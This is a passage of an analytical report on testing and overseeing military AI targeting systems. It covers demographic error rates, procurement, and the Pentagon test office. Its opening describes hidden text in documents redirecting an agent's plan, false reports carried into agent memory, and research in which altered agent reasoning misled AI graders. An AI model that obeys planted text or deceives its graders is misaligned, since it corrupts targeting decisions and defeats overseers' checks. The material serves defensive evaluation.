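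Running each test case once is not enough. If text hidden in a document changes an agent's plan in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. But if the agent handles 20 requests a day that include the document, there is a 64% chance that the hidden text will change at least one plan that day.

Repeated runs on the same document can be correlated, like video frames from one flight, so a test with many runs on a few documents can be misleading. Suppose testers run 20 planted documents 50 times each. If the correlation between runs on the same document is 0.3, the 1,000 runs provide only about as much information as 64 independent trials. Adding documents would help more than adding runs. Testers should report the success rate for the worst document as well as the average, because an enemy can reuse whatever works best. They should reset the agent's memory before each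 run, then repeat some cases without resetting it to see whether a false report affects later work.

AI graders make scoring on this scale practical, but an attacker can deceive them too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, increased graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Graders should therefore rely on the record of the agent's actions, and people should check a sample of the graders' verdicts.

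### Testing the people and the software together

Shoker and Dorsey want forces to test the model together with its operators, the interface and the command structure, because even a thorough test of an agent leaves out the staff who use it.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that some agents are unsuitable for the kill chain because the initiative and interpretation that make them useful also make human judgement ineffective. For example, an agent that merges intelligence reports determines what the commander sees. An exercise could test part of this argument by checking whether staff notice when the agent leaves out an important report.

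Testers could give several targeting cells the same cases, some with the assistant and some without, at a slow pace and at a wartime pace. They would know the right answers and would plant errors in some of the assistant's plans. They would then measure:

- how many bad plans each cell approved and how many good ones it rejected
- whether anyone opened the original reports
- how long each decision took
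- how well the cell worked after the assistant failed

The planted errors are essential because a high approval rate, as with a detector's alerts, doesn't show whether staff are still checking. Time saved can also be misleading. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Department of Defense report that an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that the faster validation doesn't show the information was more accurate.

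The main objection to such exercises is the number of people they need. Suppose a faster pace cuts the share of planted errors that staff catch from 60% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, testers would need about 95 independent judgements at each pace. If each cell reviews 20 planted errors, and the correlation between results within a cell is 0.1, they would need 14 cells at each pace. With 20 people per cell, the exercise would need 560 people across the two paces, and a contractor might replace the model a month later. By contrast, Johns and colleagues' 519 questions need no soldiers, and testers can rerun them after every update.

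The cheaper tests are most informative when a model fails them. If a small model recommends striking hospitals, a force can reject it without running an exercise. Passing is weaker evidence, because a better model does not necessarily make a safer team. Li and colleagues found that small models often made blatant errors, while the best models made subtler ones, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. A hurried officer will probably notice a hospital on a target list but may miss a poor judgement in an otherwise convincing plan.

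A force could run model tests after every update, and hold an exercise before first use and after a major change to the model, the interface or the pace of work. Showing recorded plans to individual officers could save money because it would need far fewer people than an exercise with full cells. But officers can't question a recorded plan or ask the agent for another option, so some full exercises would still be necessary.

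## Does the system fail more often on some groups of people?

All the tests so far give average error rates, which can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose a detector that looks for fighters scans 10,000 civilians. It wrongly flags 45 of the 9,000 townspeople (0.5%) and 55 of the 1,000 herders (5.5%), who carry long sticks and set out before dawn. The average false-positive rate is 1%, the same as in the earlier example, but the detector wrongly flags herders 11 times as often as townspeople.

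Real detectors have the same problem. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight person detectors on street images. Cascade RCNN, the detector that missed the fewest adults, missed about 6% of people overall but 27% of children. Only 3% of the people in the images were children, so their higher miss rate hardly affected the overall rate.

### Two errors that endanger civilians

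*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two ways biased software can harm civilians. The software can misidentify them as lawful targets, which threatens the principle of distinction. It can also fail to detect them, so that a commander underestimates the expected harm and may order a disproportionate attack.

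For each group *g*, testers can calculate:

- false-positive rate = civilians in *g* flagged as fighters / all civilians in *g*
- false-negative rate = civilians in *g* whom the software missed / all civilians in *g* who were there

The worst-group error is the highest rate in any group, and the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. In the herder example, the worst-group error is 5.5% and the gap is 5 percentage points.

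Reducing the two errors requires opposite settings, because a higher alert threshold makes a fighter detector flag fewer civilians but makes a tool that counts civilians miss more of them. The same weakness can also prevent one error and cause the other. A detector that misses a child will not nominate the child as a target, but it will also leave the child out of the casualty estimate.

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two summary measures that an international standard requires for face recognition. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which gives 3.3 for the herders. The second measure can't be calculated if any group has no errors in the test, because the geometric mean is then zero.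 Testers should therefore publish the rate and the number of people for every group as well as a summary.

### What person detectors miss

Li and colleagues labelled the apparent age of 20,115 people, the sex of 16,070 and the skin tone of 3,513. The table shows the average share of people that the eight detectors missed.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
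| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, probably in part because children take up fewer pixels. Six of the eight missed women significantly more often than men, but only at night. The night figures for children are rough because they are based on only about 70 children.

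These detectors worked on street-level images, so their error rates would not carry over to a drone, but they show how an average could distort a casualty estimate. At the night rates, a detector would find an average of 2.7 people in a family of two adults and four children. Staff who corrected for its overall miss rate of about 38% would estimate 4.4 people, which is still too low because most of the family are children, whom the detector misses more often.

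*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found the same age gap in 33 earlier methods, which missed children about 1.3 times as often as adults on average. The ratio was 1.4 for the 24 most accurate methods, so better overall accuracy had not removed the gap.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which older detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference, and three of the detectors they tested missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. But in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues labelled 16,256 images and found that face detectors did notably worse on Black people's faces. These results may be compatible, because a person detector can use the outline of the whole body, while a face detector has only the face.

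Posture also affects detection, and few fairness tests include it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared side-on. Hiding the lower body raised miss rates more than hiding the head. For one detector, a hidden knee raised the miss rate by about 28 points and a hidden eye by less than 5. Long robes and wheelchairs can also hide the legs, though the experiment did not cover them separately.

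The most relevant recent evidence comes from drone footage in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026). When the drone filmed a motionless person in earth tones from heights of 30 to 117 metres, the detectors' top 16 detections included the person in no more than 7.5% of samples. They included a person walking along a trail in up to 92% of frames filmed from 117 metres. The test used one site and very few people, so it cannot separate the effects of clothing, posture and background. But a farmer resting in a field or a wounded civilian would be about as hard to detect as the motionless person.

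Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not compare false positives between groups, because when a detector mistakes a bush for a pedestrian, there is no person whose age or sex they could record. Targeting tests can make this comparison when the software flags a civilian as a fighter, because that civilian belongs to a group, but testers must know that the person was a civilian.

### What face recognition adds

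The most thorough public tests of differences between groups are of face recognition, which is a different task from finding a person. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, evaluated the software that police use to search their national database. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, among about 180,000 custody images. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match.

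| Group | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the average rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was 9.9%. Testing by ethnicity alone would have given a rate of 5.5% for Black people, which is much too high for the men and much too low for the women.

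The threshold also determines how large the disparity looks. Black women had about 100 times as many false matches as White women at 0.8, but about five times as many at 0.7. The gap between them was 10 percentage points at 0.8 and 57 at 0.7. A report can therefore make either threshold look fairer by giving only the ratio or only the gap.

The strictest setting produced no false matches, but it found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black people, compared with 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people. The test included only 60 Black women, so by the zero-failure rule, up to about 5% of Black women could still get false matches at that setting.

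Police chiefs raised the threshold in September 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the change a month later. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the stricter setting cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained about losing leads. A targeting cell under pressure to produce more nominations could face the same choice. Better software can make that choice easier. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a replacement algorithm reports settings that are accurate and show no significant variation between groups.

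American tests have found larger disparities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that in NIST's tests, the top performer of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best systems, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Extreme ratios are unreliable because estimates for small groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one face recognition company put the difference between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. But the NIST tests used good photographs, and the federation notes some evidence that disparities grow as images get worse.

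The number of people in a group who suffer errors also depends on how often the software is used on that group. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7. Black women would make up 37% of these matches if police searched for equal numbers of people from each group, but 9% if the searches reflected the mix of people police actually arrest. Similarly, a force that flies over herders' land ten times as often as over the town will flag more herders by mistake, even if its detector has the same error rate for both groups.

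### Which groups should testers include?

The standard categories of age, sex and skin tone leave out much of what could cause errors in targeting software. The table lists possible causes, some of them from SIPRI.

| Trait | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Age | A civilian count leaves out children because they look small |
| Sex | A model trained on male fighters treats men as suspects |
| Skin tone | Poor exposure hides a person from a daylight camera |
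| Disability | A detector misses wheelchair users, or software reads a deaf person's lack of response as hostile |
| Dress | Robes hide the legs, or earth colours blend into the ground |
| Region | Software takes celebratory gunfire or a religious gathering for military activity |
| Occupation | A camera operator's equipment or a plumber's pipes look like a weapon |

War can change the makeup of a population. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. A test set that matched the population before the war would then include too few of them.

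Testers must also compare groups under the same conditions. Suppose a detector misses 10% of men and 8% of women by day, and 40% of men and 36% of women at night. If testers film 80% of the men by day but only 20% of the women, the detector will appear to miss 16% of men and about 30% of women, although it does better on women in both conditions. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, to explain why the choice of subgroups can determine what a bias test finds.

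### Proxies that never name a group

Software can treat groups differently without any data on ethnicity, age or disability. It often relies on proxies, which are indirect signs of something it cannot detect directly. SIPRI gives the examples of using prepaid phone cards and moving in armed groups as signs that someone is a fighter. But in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones, and men may carry weapons to hunt or attend a festival.

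Combining proxies can multiply the difference between groups. Suppose 60% of herders and 10% of townspeople use prepaid phones, and 50% of herders and 5% of townspeople travel before dawn. If the two habits are independent within each group, 30% of herders and 0.5% of townspeople have both. A rule that flags people with both habits would flag innocent herders 60 times as often as innocent townspeople, even though the data don't label anyone as a herder.

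A model that treats an unusual walk as a sign of a concealed weapon may similarly flag people with a limp, an artificial leg or a heavy load. Software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present can make the opposite error and miss people who have no phone.

Deleting ethnicity from the data would leave these differences in place and prevent testers from measuring them. It is better to keep group labels in the test set but out of the fielded system. Testers can then switch off one proxy at a time and see how much each group's error rate changes.

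### The arithmetic of 216 cells

Testing every combination of traits and test conditions quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, three age bands, three skin tones, four kinds of dress and three sensors make 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 combinations. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each combination, or about 648,000 trials in all. Including disability, occupation, distance and light would add many more combinations.

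Testers can reduce the number of passes needed by having three sensors film each person at the same time, in which case 216,000 passes by people of 72 kinds would fill all the cells. Further reductions require assumptions.

Pooling merges cells, for example by testing all children together. It works if the merged cells behave alike, but otherwise it can hide a group with a high failure rate. If the software failed on 5% of people in one of the 72 cells that involve children and never in the other 71, and each cell had the same number of people, the pooled failure rate would be 0.07%, which is within the limit.

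Hierarchical models pool partially. They combine each cell's own result with the average of similar cells, and give the cell's result more weight when it rests on more trials:

estimate = *w* × cell's rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of trials in the cell, and *k* sets how much weight the average gets. Statisticians estimate *k* from how much the cells differ. For a cell with 5 failures in 50 trials, an average rate of 2% and a *k* of 150 give an estimate of 4%. This is reasonable if the five failures were partly bad luck, but it understates the danger if the cell really is unusual. A simpler model gives each trait a separate effect and needs only 11 numbers to describe all 216 cells, but it would miss a problem that arises only when traits combine, like the false matches for Black women.

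Targeted sampling puts most of the trials where the risk seems highest. Testers could start with 100 trials in each cell, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in any cell where the failure rate is 3%. They could then run 3,000 new trials in each of the 20 most worrying cells. This would take 81,600 trials in total, about an eighth of the number needed to run 3,000 in every cell. The guarantees for the other 196 cells would be much weaker, so testers should choose the 20 partly by who is likely to be near the targets and how serious an error would be.

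### What militaries have tested

No armed force appears to have published error rates by group for a targeting system. SIPRI drew its findings from published research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The findings therefore explain how bias could cause harm, but do not measure how often it does. SIPRI also notes that bias does not feature in the outcome documents of UN talks on autonomous weapons, citing a 2024 fact sheet on gender from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

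The US Department of Defense has looked for bias in software other than targeting systems. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes two public exercises, called bias bounties, that focused at first on language models, starting with open-source chatbots (ExecutiveGov, 2024). A later exercise examined three language models for use in military medicine and found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the findings included demographic bias, but the department gave few details.

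As with red teaming, a count of problems is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into finding them, but the exercises show that the department can organise a public search for bias. In a similar exercise for targeting, people who know a region could look for ordinary scenes that a detector mistakes for military activity, and testers could then turn those scenes into a repeatable test.

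### Should error rates be equal?

A buyer whose main goal is equal error rates across groups can choose the wrong system. Of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap between adults and children, at 13 points, but it missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. Cascade RCNN had a wider gap but missed only 5% of adults and 27% of children. A buyer who compared the two detectors by their error rate on the group each missed most often would choose Cascade RCNN.

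But helping the worst-off group sometimes increases total harm. Suppose engineers change the herder detector so that it wrongly flags 1.2% of each group. False flags fall from 55 to 12 among herders but rise from 45 to 108 among townspeople, so the total rises from 100 to 120. A commander who wants the fewest mistakes would keep the old version, unless they also think no community should face a much higher risk than another. The law doesn't clearly settle this. Humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction" on grounds such as race, sex or religion, but SIPRI finds it unclear whether that prohibition applies to choosing targets as well as to treating prisoners.

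A detector also cannot meet every definition of fairness at once. The earlier detector with 9% precision would reach 49% in a group where valid targets were ten times as common, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. Engineers could equalize precision only by making the error rates unequal. This conflict arises unless the detector is perfect or valid targets are equally common in both groups. Forces should report both the false-positive rate, which measures the risk to a civilian, and precision, which analysts need to judge how far to trust an alert.

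Separate thresholds for each group could equalise one kind of error. But the software would then have to decide which group each person belongs to, and an occupying force could use that capability for many other purposes. Collecting test data raises a similar concern, because experts told SIPRI that making data fit a local population also involves surveillance. A safer method may be to follow the British face recognition tests, which used photographs of people who had given informed consent. A force could film paid volunteers of different ages, in local dress and with local tools, without building a database of the people it watches. Volunteers on a test range would be less useful for testing proxies, such as phone use, that depend on how a community lives.

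Another objection is political. The January 2026 US strategy, which demands objective models, reflects a suspicion that fairness work means adjusting a system's output to suit a social goal. Changing scores by group could do that, but measuring errors by group only shows how accurate the system is for each one. A detector that misses a quarter of the children in front of it is inaccurate, so even a buyer who cares only about accuracy has reason to want those measurements.

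### When nobody knows who was a civilian

Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a system fails more often on some groups. Companies may refuse to disclose their training data, though some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to that data. Armed forces also have a reason to hide test results for each group, because an enemy who learns that a detector rarely flags women or people in certain clothes can disguise fighters to look like them.

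Even with full access, investigators often can't establish whether a person was a civilian, particularly where fighters wear no uniform. The force's records may contain the same assumption as the software, such as that any man of a certain age in a certain place is a lawful target. SIPRI (2024) cites research on the practice of treating men this way. Suppose a detector flags 100 young men, of whom 60 are fighters. If staff assume that every young man in the area is a fighter, they will record 100 correct alerts and a false-positive rate of zero. Engineers who retrain the detector on those records will teach it the same assumption.

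## Who can check a classified system?

A force can keep its error rates, test images and strike records secret, which leaves most people unable to check whether its targeting software works. Even people with access rarely see everything they need. The company that built the truck detector has its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but may never be told what it flagged in a war. The unit that flies the drone has that information, but may have no right to examine the weights.

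### What each checker needs and has

The table describes the position in the United States.

| Checker | Needs | Has |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results from the field | Weights and training data, but often no view of classified networks |
| Programme office | Weights, training data and the right to test | Whatever it negotiated in the contract |
| Independent military testers | A copy of the model, raw test data and secure rooms | Legal authority over major programmes, but few staff |
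| Inspectors general | Logs, orders and witnesses | Wide access, though the defence secretary can halt an inquiry on national security grounds and must then give Congress the reasons |
| Legislators | Results, and staff who can interpret them | Classified briefings and GAO's audits |
| Cleared outside experts | The same access as testers, and freedom to publish a verdict | Access by invitation |
| Other states | Enough detail to test a seller's or an ally's claims | What the owner chooses to share |
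| The public | Unclassified results | Annual test reports, when the department posts them |

Secret data and tactics are the most obvious barrier. An image from a spy satellite reveals how much the satellite can see, so its owner may refuse to put it in a test set that contractors or allies will handle. People who do see secret material often can't publish what they learn from it. GAO's auditors chose some of their cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. But in the summer of 2026 the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

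Another barrier is that armed forces largely check themselves. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that military testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want weapons fielded quickly. After a strike goes wrong, the command that ordered it may also run the investigation, hold the logs and decide what to release. The public has still not seen the report on the Minab school strike.

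Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to deal with this problem, after soldiers in Vietnam had died with jammed M16 rifles. Its director reports to the defence secretary and Congress rather than to one of the services. But the office cannot stop a programme when it finds a fault, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

### How contracts limit testing

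The remaining barrier is commercial ownership. Which tests are possible depends on what the buyer secured in the contract, often years earlier.

| Test | What testers need from the contractor |
|---|---|
| Error rates on withheld images | A copy of the model, or a way to query it without showing the contractor the images |
| Randomising the final layer to check heat maps | The weights, and permission to alter them |
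| Red teaming by attackers with full knowledge | The weights |
| Checking that no test image was used in training | The training data |
| Rerunning the model after a strike | An archived copy of the version in use that day |
| Retesting after an update | Notice of every change, and a continuing right to test |

A team that can only send images to the contractor's server can still measure recall and false positives, which are the most important results. It can't do most of the other tests, and it can't be sure that the server runs the same model as the drone.

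Under US procurement rules, the government's rights to a product's data depend partly on who paid to develop it. Companies paid for most leading AI models themselves, so the government gets few rights beyond those it negotiates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 federal AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements. Most of these were for AI as a service, which the vendor provides continuously and can keep changing.

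The Maven programme is one of the 13 purchases. Officials told GAO that the department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible, and then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, but still wanted more training in writing the clauses afterwards. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, officials in a hurry bought a planning tool through an existing contract, then found they could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Thirteen purchases can't represent all federal AI, but they show how a buyer can lose the ability to test a system before anyone has written a test plan.

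Contractors have good reasons to resist giving access. If a model's weights leaked, a rival or an enemy could get the product of an enormous investment. Access can also be expensive. The Army rejected one proposal to license targeting software for its new infantry vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols, and keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. Publishing these expectations would help most with access to model weights and training data, because a supplier that knows it must provide them can include the cost in its bid. If the buyer asks after signing, the supplier can set its own price or refuse.

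### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. This cut the civilian workforce by 63% to 76%, depending on which figure is used for its earlier size. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians had worked there. A GAO audit lists 89 authorised civilian posts for that month, while two lawmakers who cite the same audit give 126.

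Some posts have since returned, as GAO's figures show:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six just after it and, if the list stayed the same length, about four in January 2026.

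Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). Critics reply that an independent check on the services' own tests is not redundant. In a letter published by Warren's office (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts.

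GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. When the department stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the raw test data, the office had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Staff told GAO that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops.

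The department may have been right about some duplication, but it could have shown this by listing tests that two offices had both run. The evidence so far favors the critics, though GAO relied heavily on the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size.

AI programmes face a further risk because many of the rules protecting their testing are not in statute. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The board can't waive the legal requirement that the director approve operational test plans for major programmes. But the rules on withheld data and model cards come from a departmental manual, so they are presumably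 easier to set aside.

Congress has begun to respond. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The 2025 reorganisation had abolished the senior deputy posts. Another section covers a repository for test data, which could reduce the department's dependence on a contractor. The bill was not yet law then. An earlier Senate version, as summarised by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems. The commander would not be an independent tester if the command also bought or used those systems.

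### Can a supplier know or limit how its model is used?

A supplier could in principle act as another check by refusing certain uses or watching for them. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far a supplier can do this.

Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

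Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

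The department's position is partly reasonable, since a commander can't rely on software that a company might withdraw in the middle of a war. But under the ruling, a supplier that insists on limits can lose the department as a customer, and a competitor may accept the work without those limits. By May the department had raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match.

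A contractual limit is also hard to enforce if the supplier can't see what the customer does. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A supplier doesn't receive prompts or output from a network with no outside connection, so it can't tell whether staff reviewed each target or approved the whole list at once.

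*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, would allow AI for targeting only in a cloud that the supplier can monitor and suspend. A neutral auditor whom both sides accept would check compliance, and the supplier could see the legal analysis behind each use. The auditor is the most promising part, because one cleared auditor is a smaller security risk than a company's monitoring staff. Armed forces are unlikely to let a supplier suspend the service. Even with full monitoring, the supplier would see only that staff had approved a pickup truck as a target, and would need the force's intelligence to know whether the truck was a launcher.

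### Proving a result without revealing the system

Cryptography offers partial ways around secrecy and commercial ownership. The simplest is a commitment. Before a test, the contractor calculates

commitment = H(model weights, random number),

where H is the kind of hash function used in hash chains, and gives the result to the testers. The commitment tells them nothing useful about the weights, but the contractor can't later claim to have submitted a different model. The testers commit to their images, labels and pass mark in the same way, so they can't swap in easier images after seeing the score.

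If the testers commit to each image separately, they can later reveal a few without revealing the rest. An auditor could pick 59 images at random and check their labels. If all 59 are right, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that no more than 5% of the labels in the whole set are wrong.

If the contractor and the testers don't trust each other, they can run the model on the images in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The contractor loads the encrypted weights, the testers load the encrypted images, and only the score comes out. The chip signs a statement identifying the program that ran. This already works for large models. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips.

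Enclaves are weaker against someone who can physically reach the machine. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost under $1,000. The contractor and the force should therefore not host the test. A guarded site run by a third party would be safer.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It can convince a checker that "the committed model scored at least 95% on the committed test set" while revealing neither the model nor the images. Engineers turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials (sums of powers of a variable, such as *x*² + 3*x*), which hold only if every step is right. The checker then tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker picks from *q* possible points,

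chance that a false claim passes ≤ *d*/*q*.

With a degree of one billion and about 10⁷⁶ possible points, the chance is below 1 in 10⁶⁶. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof for a full run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 3,150 test prompts would keep one machine busy for about 33 days. Many machines can share the work, and proofs for a small image detector should take much less computation, but many current language models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The method also works with whole numbers, so engineers usually have to convert the model first. As with compression for a drone, they then have to show that the converted model makes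 the same decisions as the original.

These methods can prove a given model's score on a given set of images, but not that the images match the conditions in which a unit will use the detector, or that the labels are right. A contractor could also test many versions privately and prove only the best result, unless the testers register every attempt in advance. The model on the drone may differ from the one tested, so the drone's hardware would have to confirm the model's hash at startup. No armed force appears to have used enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs in a published test of targeting software.

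### Does publishing test results help an enemy?

In late July 2026 the department removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from the office's public website. According to Responsible Statecraft, the department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Staff with a military access card can still read the reports on a restricted site.

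The argument is plausible. One report might mention that a sensor struggles in dust, and another that a unit in a dusty region has just received it. AI makes such connections much easier to find. A table of the truck detector's recall by weather and disguise would help an enemy decide when to move its launchers and what to cover them with.

The removal does little to protect the old reports, however. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found on 17 August that they were still available on the department's website to anyone with the direct link, and it has posted its own copies. The case for secrecy is stronger for future reports, but the law already provides for sensitive findings. If a report is classified or controlled, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling.

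Secrecy can also protect a department from embarrassment. Tom Christie, who ran the test office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind an earlier decision to keep a report offline was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online.

Between full publication and none, a force has several options for the truck detector:

| Disclosure | What outsiders could judge | What an enemy could learn |
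|---|---|---|
| Full results by condition | Whether the detector suits the place where the force uses it | When and how to hide launchers |
| Overall error rates, with the number of independent trials | How well it works on average, and how strong the evidence is | Its general quality |
| Categories of failure, such as "confuses farm equipment with launchers" | Whether civilians are at risk, and whether the contractor fixes known faults | Where to start looking for weaknesses |
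| A cleared panel's verdict | Whether outsiders with access agree with the force | Very little |

Overall error rates are the easiest test results to justify publishing. If a force reported that testers showed the detector 3,150 independent harmless objects and saw no false alerts, anyone could calculate an upper bound on its false-alert rate, and an enemy would learn almost nothing it could act on. Because an average can hide a much higher rate for some people, the force could also publish the error rate for the worst-affected group without naming the group, so that fighters would not know whom to imitate. If that group were herders, they would not know they were the ones at risk, which is a real loss, but legislators would know there was a problem to ask about.

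Publishing categories of failure requires more care, because a report that the detector mistakes farm equipment for launchers could help an enemy choose decoys. The same report could also lead aid workers or farmers to warn the force about places where such equipment is common. A force could wait a fixed time for the contractor to correct a fault before publishing it, as software companies do with security flaws, and wait longer only if a named official explains the reason to Congress.

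A cleared panel can examine everything, including the conditions under which the detector fails, but the public has to trust the panel. Its members may soften their criticism if the department they are judging can end their access. Fixed terms, members chosen by someone outside the department, and a right to publish dissents would reduce that pressure. The panel should also publish what it asked to see and what the department refused, because a favourable verdict means much less if the panel never saw the images the detector got wrong.

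## Would these checks have caught errors seen in recent wars?

Because armed forces keep most strike records secret, outsiders must judge recent errors from leaks, journalism and counts of the dead. The best-documented case involving Maven is the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The main cause seems to have been a wrong entry in a target database. Tests of an AI model would probably not have found that entry, though a test of the whole targeting process might have.

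### How a school became a target

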